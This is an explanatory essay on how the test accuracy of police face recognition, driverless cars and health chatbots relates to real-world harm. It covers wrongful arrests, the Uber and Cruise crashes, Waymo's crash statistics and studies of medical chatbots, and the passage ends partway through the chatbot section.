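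## Police face recognition, accurate in tests and wrong in arrests

Face recognition tests have clear right answers, unlike most tests of professional work. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so testers can count errors over millions of pairs without asking for anyone's opinion. The best programs do extremely well on these tests, but police officers using such programs have arrested people for crimes they had nothing to do with.

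### Matching and searching

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a set of numbers and compares two sets to get a similarity score. In *one-to-one* matching, the program checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example when a traveller's face has to match a passport. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has chosen. A *false match* pairs photographs of two different people, and a *miss* is a failure to pair two photographs of the same person. As with the sepsis alarm, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more misses.

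In a *one-to-many* search, a program compares the police's picture of someone they want to identify (the *probe*) with every photograph in a database. A false match does more harm in this kind of search. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, whereas a false match in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

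### How NIST tests the programs

NIST runs the best-known public tests. Developers send it their algorithms as compiled "black boxes", which testers can run but can't see inside, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. The developers never see the test photographs. For searches, NIST measures how often an algorithm misses someone who is in the database when its false positive rate is 3 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. The *false positive rate* is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that produce a match anyway. Holding this rate constant stops developers from reducing misses by accepting more false matches.

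Face recognition systems now rarely miss a match when the photographs are good. In 2023 the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces correctly in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the Japanese company NEC's system a miss rate of 0.15% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In August 2026 Idemia reported that it ranked first in all the mugshot searches and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry had made, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

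Lower-ranked algorithms also do well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers one-to-one results from March 2026. The algorithm ranked 112th failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs of the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million pairs of different people.

Most of the photographs behind these figures are much better than those a shop camera records. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) relied mainly on 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" pictures of 12.3 million people, with three smaller sets of less controlled ones. People who sit for a mugshot or a visa photograph face the camera in decent light. Border photographs are worse, but the traveller is still standing in front of a camera.

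In a June 2026 talk, Grother (*Face Recognition*, 2026) said that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old or manipulated, and the image has no serious quality problems. Otherwise, performance can be much worse. In searches of 1.6 million border photographs, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

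Poor pictures can also produce false matches. Grother gave an example in which two different people's faces got a high similarity score when the image was only 32 by 24 pixels. Police therefore can't assume that a bad picture will produce no match, which would be a fairly safe way to fail.

### What a large database does to a small error rate

Suppose a program has a chance *f* of matching two photographs of different people, and a database holds photographs of *N* people. If the person in the probe is not in the database, each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. The search as a whole avoids one only if all *N* comparisons do, so:

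P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at one in a million, the results are:

| People in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 |

The first row is Grother's example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. Even there, 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches a day.

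An owner can compensate by raising the threshold. To get the false positive rate for 12 million people down to 3 in 1,000, *f* would have to be about one in four billion. The higher threshold causes more misses, especially for poor images.

The formula assumes that a search is *N* separate comparisons, but Grother notes that some algorithms work differently and have a roughly constant false positive rate as the database grows. It also assumes that *f* is the same for every pair of people, but identical twins often score above the threshold, as do some siblings. The database may therefore contain a few people who are much more likely than one in a million to match a given stranger's picture.

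### Lists that always have someone on them

The calculation above assumes that the program reports only candidates who score above a threshold. Police investigators often use a different setting that returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. If the person in the probe is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Grother describes the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation as 100%.

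In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches that each return a list of eight candidates, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them, a base rate of 60%. A perfect algorithm puts the culprit on all 600 of those lists. Even so, only 600 of the 8,000 candidates, or 7.5%, are the right person, and the other 400 lists contain only innocent people. No improvement to the algorithm could change these figures.

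A threshold offers little protection if the user can keep lowering it. Grother illustrates this with Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. In his example, a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing, and a second at 42 returns two leads, though the faces are no more similar to the probe image than before. In Grother's slides, a person compares each lead with the probe image and then investigates it using other information about the case, so the safety of either setting depends on someone doing both.

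### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The evidence against Robert Williams began with two blurry surveillance photos, according to Metro Times. A face recognition search flagged his driver's licence photo as a likely match for the man in the store's security video, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2024).

Police then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the person who picked him out, a security contractor, had not been in the store and had only watched the video. The identification was not independent evidence, because it rested on the same blurry pictures as the software's match. The digital-rights group EFF explains that line-ups of this kind are unreliable because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect. An innocent person it finds is therefore likely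 to resemble the suspect more closely than anyone else in the line-up.

According to EFF, Williams was out of the state on the day of the theft, so evidence that did not depend on his face could have cleared him. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, says on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that, according to his lawsuit, the detective left important facts out of the warrant application and so misled the magistrate who approved it. The ACLU also says that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time. The police department says in a statement printed in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement* that officers were following general policies on technology, identification and arrests, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards.

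Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters. He spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, where he had to sleep on a cement floor.

Detroit settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and accepting a set of rules. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) attaches the police directives and the forms that officers must use. Together with the terms reported in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* and MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, it requires the following:

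- Officers may not arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that they run straight after one.
- Examiners and investigators must fill in a lead report and a vetting report for each search.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.
- A federal court supervises compliance for four years.

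The rule on line-ups is the most useful, because it addresses the mistake in Williams's case. A ban on arrests based only on a match would still have allowed his, since the police also had an identification. The department had already tightened its policies on line-ups and face recognition in 2023, after the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

### Who gets the false matches

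Williams is Black, and his lawyers argue that the technology is racially biased as well as flawed. *Gender Shades* (2018), the audit that made this a public issue, covered the related task of guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by gender and skin type. The products were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

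In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* to see whether naming the companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison is good evidence that public audits can get companies to fix a problem, but weaker evidence that the products improved in general, since the companies now knew what kind of test to expect.

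Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* notes that NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions from such research. NIST (2019) tested recognition directly, running 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Most had different error rates for different groups. False matches were more common for women, for East Asian and African faces, and for the oldest and youngest people, but the size of the difference varied greatly between algorithms.

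*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, uses the same NIST study to defend the industry. Anyone can submit an algorithm to NIST, so the worst results came from products that police might never use. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. For most algorithms, Black men also had lower miss rates than white men. ITIF is right that large differences are avoidable, but a fairer algorithm only helps the people police search for if the police use it.

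Differences persist in newer products. Grother's 2026 slides give false match rates for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, using a single threshold that allowed about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. When both people were men aged 20 to 35 from Poland, the rate was about 1 in 16,000. When both were Nigerian women over 65, it was about 1 in 72, more than 200 times as high.

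NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses and false matches tend to have different causes. Misses happen when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person, and better photography can prevent them. False matches happen even with excellent pictures, so a police force cannot fix them by buying better cameras. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group, which makes it worse at telling people in that group apart.

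The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The chance that the software falsely matches two people is 1 in 100,000 if both are from the smaller group, 1 in 10 million if both are from the larger group and zero if they are from different groups. Police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database. The smaller group gets about 200 false matches and the larger group about 8. If police arrest more people from a group and so add more of their faces to the database, that group gets more false matches even if the software stays the same.

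### The British police database

British forces have used an algorithm with this problem. They search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* says that specially trained operators run the searches and that the government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, gives the false positive rates:

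| Group | False positive rate | False positives per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

As in NIST's tests, these rates apply to searches for people who are not in the database. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the laboratory got these figures at a lower setting of the tool, so they don't apply to every search. Police could have chosen a stricter setting, but it would have returned fewer matches. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed it because it produced fewer potential suspects.

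Some of the suspects lost this way would probably have been true matches. But police see the benefit of a correct lead directly, while much of the harm from a wrong one falls on a stranger. If nobody records what happened to the people the software wrongly suggested, a lower threshold will look better than it is.

Outside supervision did not correct this either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says it learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, the association of elected police commissioners, concluded in a statement that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also had the laboratory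 test an Idemia algorithm for a planned national service, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025).

### Is a match only a lead?

Defenders of police face recognition say the software only suggests whom to investigate, so an officer who makes an arrest without other evidence is the one at fault. ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor accepted part of this argument after the Detroit settlement, saying that police can take a lead and then do "old-fashioned police work" to see if the person might be guilty.

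Recent cases suggest that some officers skip that work even where the rules require it. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky, after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the police department's policy already treated matches as leads and did not allow officers to use them to establish identity, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined to give the detective immunity at this stage, but did not decide what the detective had done.

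A woman from Tennessee who spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match is suing police in North Dakota. She claims they treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without any supporting evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In June 2026, Robert Dillon, from Florida, sued several law enforcement agencies over an arrest that he blames on the technology (ABC News, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same error in Jacksonville, Florida, where police treated candidates from a search as grounds for arrest.

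CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Like other counts of reported cases, this one can't give an error rate, and it is probably too low. The known cases tend to involve people who could prove they were somewhere else and who found a lawyer. Other people wrongly arrested may have had no alibi or accepted a plea deal.

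Even when officers do check the software's match, they may not catch a mistake, because comparing photographs of strangers is hard. Grother's slides cite a 2018 study in which trained face examiners varied widely in accuracy, and he concludes that software is now far better than people at this task, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. An officer who agrees with the software's top candidate therefore adds little. The software chose that candidate out of millions for looking like the man in the picture, so even the wrong person will usually look right. People may still be better at ruling someone out, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures.

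A good check has to use information that the software didn't have, such as where the person was that day. Such a check would probably have cleared Williams and Osorio before their arrests. So the defence is right that officers made the final mistake in these cases, but that does not show that police have a competent way of identifying suspects. Grother treats the algorithm and the human reviewer as a single system with a single false alarm rate, but NIST's accuracy figures cover only the algorithm. Detroit has agreed to an audit of every warrant since 2017 that officers obtained with the help of face recognition. The audit could help fill this gap by showing how many of those warrants had independent evidence behind them.

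## Driverless cars, showing that rare failures are rare

NIST can run a face recognition program on millions of pairs of photographs and count its mistakes. A driverless car's worst mistakes are much harder to count, because even human drivers rarely make them. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car with ten times that death rate would still go about 9 million miles between deaths on average, so an ordinary test drive would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

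### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *F*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* miles without a death wants to know how high *F* could still be. By convention, the tester rules out any value of *F* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the *95% upper bound*, which solves:

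(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so:

*F* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule works for any test without failures. A language model that produces no catastrophic output in GDPval's 220 tasks might still produce such output in about 1.4% of tasks (3 divided by 220).

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to cars. To show that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, the cars in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

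Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, with only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After a death, the developer has to compare the car's death rate with that of human drivers, which takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. The calculation that gives 275 million miles without a death gives 3.9 million without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash reported to the police.

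One objection is that this assumes nothing is known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. The writer and colleagues therefore calculated how far a record of safe driving raises the confidence a developer already has. They also found that strong claims are hard to prove, and that a developer's confidence after a safe record depends heavily on how confident it was before. So the developer still needs good evidence from sources other than road driving.

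### Other kinds of evidence

Developers begin by limiting the car to an *operational design domain*, the set of speeds, roads, places and weather it is meant to handle. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves at up to 45 mph on mapped city and rural roads, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes these limits in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A narrow domain leaves less to test, but the results are weak evidence of how the car would drive outside it.

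Simulation can supply huge numbers of miles cheaply. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds a driving program with realistic traffic and counts its crashes. In about 6,000 runs, the program Autoware Universe crashed once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the program the true position of every object around it, so they tested its route planning but not its ability to detect objects.

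A *scenario test* puts the software into a specific dangerous situation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Scenario tests are far more efficient than waiting for the same situations to occur on the road, but they only cover situations that someone already knows about.

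On a closed course, engineers can push a dummy in front of a real car and test its sensors, software and brakes together, but they can try only a small number of situations this way.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a car is safe enough to release. Waymo's starts from the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company divides that risk into separate hazards, decides what would be acceptable for each, and checks the evidence. For example, the claim that a car will stop for someone crossing a dark road depends on smaller claims that the sensors detect a person far enough away, that the software predicts where the person is going, and that the brakes respond in time. A reviewer can then ask for the test behind each one. But a safety case can miss a hazard that the people who wrote it did not think of, and they usually work for the company that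 wants to release the car.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
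|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

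The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited for one second. Uber had programmed this delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then, hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car was going 39 mph just before it hit her.

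Uber was relying on the operator to step in. She had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The other factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's own crossing, which drugs may have affected. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In the earlier formula for serious harm, the chance of catching an error therefore depended almost entirely on one person staying alert through long stretches in which nothing went wrong.

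A closed-course test could have found the software fault before the crash if engineers had pushed a dummy and a bicycle across the road in the dark, away from a crosswalk, as the car approached at 45 mph. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact and needed roughly 140 feet to stop within Uber's own braking limits, so a correct prediction at that point would have let it stop in time. A simulation like TeraSim's test of Autoware would have missed the fault, because it gives the software each object's type. Catching the operator problem required a different check, such as watching recordings from the camera already pointed at her.

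Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history after reclassifying it, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a crash.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car then dragged her beneath it, likely injuring her further, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which cites the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA.

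Even an excellent driver might not have avoided the first impact. Moving on afterwards was a separate failure, and a test that ends when the car hits something would not have found it. A closed-course test could have continued after the impact, with a dummy trapped under the car, and passed the car only if it stayed still. Engineers would also need to test minor collisions, where moving out of traffic is often the right response. It is hard for the car to tell the two situations apart when its cameras can't see the person.

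Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. RAND had considered this danger in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Putting cars on the road early may help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

### Waymo's record

Waymo is the only company with enough published mileage for a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the five areas its safety data covers. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

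| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for error in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results have changed little since Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the period up to March.

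The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, had found the same reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But they had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

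In most of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues, who work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, because better driving software has limited influence over the car behind.

### An independent count

Between 2021 and 2024, companies had to report even slight contact to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report small crashes to anyone. To make the data comparable, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, which can make a minor bump costly. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

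Of these crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%.

The results by city are less certain. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. Streetsblog (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect differences in which crashes people report to the police.

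This study is more independent than Waymo's own, but it still uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions can be incomplete. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the same kind of reports. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag had gone off, the model classified 20 as too minor to report because their descriptions didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking a separate airbag field, but they could not recover every missing fact.

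Jang also compared the mix of crash types, a method that doesn't depend on Waymo's or anyone else's mileage data. In rear-end crashes involving a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, human drivers are in the striking vehicle as often as in the struck one. Driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.14, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45. The method can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall, but it supports the claim that they seldom run into the car in front.

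### The human baseline

Waymo builds its baseline from police records and state estimates of miles driven. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The baseline also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles nationally, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Comparing Waymo's cars with the 1.9 figure would make them look much worse than they are.

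NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but the estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

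The estimated reduction in crashes also depends heavily on the local human crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions are 90% and 71%. Waymo's data on human mileage can't be split by time of day, although crashes are generally more common late at night.

Injury figures also need careful reading because a driverless car on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that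 set them off have also fallen, by 82%. This is convincing evidence that the cars have fewer serious collisions.

The average human driver is also a low standard. The baseline includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog calls the human safety bar "way too low". Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulation, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover on real roads, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo can partly answer the objection that its cars are safer simply because they are newer. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model human-driven cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

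The average across today's drivers is still the right baseline for judging whether replacing them would reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a comparison with careful drivers, but Waymo says there is no public data for one.

### Deaths and rare situations

Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that is not enough to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of causing at most one death, so even one death would make the result inconclusive. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

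Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries, for a total of only three crashes. It classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Each unknown case that turned out to be serious would lower the 95% reduction by nearly two percentage points.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Even on those roads, a dangerous fault can have little effect on the average. If Waymo's cars injured people at 100 times the average human rate in a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000, their overall injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

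Waymo has faced recalls and investigations over cars that drove past stopped school buses. A car that does this usually hits nobody, so the mistake doesn't appear in any crash rate, but it removes a protection for children crossing the road. Teoh and colleagues report that the NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

After IIHS published its results, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by a single incident or viral video. That is good advice for estimating a crash rate, but a single incident can reveal a software fault, as one did in Tempe, and every car running the same software may have that fault. Human drivers vary more, so when a street floods, some will turn back. Waymo had to suspend its service in Atlanta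 because its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

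## Health chatbots, the model's score and the patient's decision

Unlike a driverless car, which carries out its own decisions, a health chatbot only gives advice. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what people tell the chatbot, how it answers and what they then do. Most medical tests of language models measure only the answer.

### Exam questions and conversations

The first tests used exam questions. The best-known set, MedQA, has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2 got 86.5% of them right, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper about using panels of language models to grade medical answers. Exam questions have agreed answers and are easy to score. But they present the relevant facts clearly and include the right answer in a short list of options, while a patient may write only that her chest feels strange. *No-Harm-Jury* also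 cites an evaluation in which doctors rated 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions as unsafe.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations instead. Each one ends with a message from a patient or a health professional, and the model has to write the next reply. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones the reply meets:

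Score = points for the criteria met / total of all the positive points

A rubric can deduct points for dangerous advice, but points earned elsewhere in the reply can offset the deduction. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. An invented rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to have the baby seen today, 6 for asking how old the baby is and 4 for explaining how to take a temperature, and deducts 8 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for babies. A reply that only tells the parent to have the baby seen today scores 10/20, or 50%. A reply that does all three but also recommends aspirin scores 12/20, or 60%.

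A chatbot's answers to the same message also vary, and most people ask only once. HealthBench has a second measure for this, the *worst-of-k* score. The tester collects several answers to each message and works out how low the lowest of *k* answers would be on average:

Worst-of-*k* = average over all conversations of E[min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)]

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores of *k* answers to one message, and E is the expected value. If a model scores 80 nine times out of ten and 20 the other time, its average is 74. The chance that eight answers all score 80 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, so its worst-of-8 score is 0.43 × 80 + 0.57 × 20, or about 46. HELM's robustness score also took the worst of several results, but it used reworded versions of a question, while worst-of-*k* repeats the same question. When HealthBench came out, AiNews reported that newer models had improved on worst-of-*k*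 too.

OpenAI now mostly quotes a later version, HealthBench Professional. Its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 63.4% for that model, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores include a penalty for long replies, because a model could otherwise meet more criteria by writing more. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so a gap of two or three points between companies means little. The launch page doesn't include a worst-of-*k* score.

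People who use ChatGPT for free may get health answers similar in quality to those paying users get. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, its free default model, did about as well as its best models on the company's health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

### The Oxford experiment

In HealthBench the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the test can't measure how well people describe their symptoms or what they do with the reply. A team at Oxford led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, studied both with 1,298 members of the public. They published a preprint in 2025 and the journal version in 2026.

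Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care the person needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

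| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the first column to argue that tests of these models start too late, after someone has already turned the patient's experience into a clear question. People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than the control group, who didn't have one.

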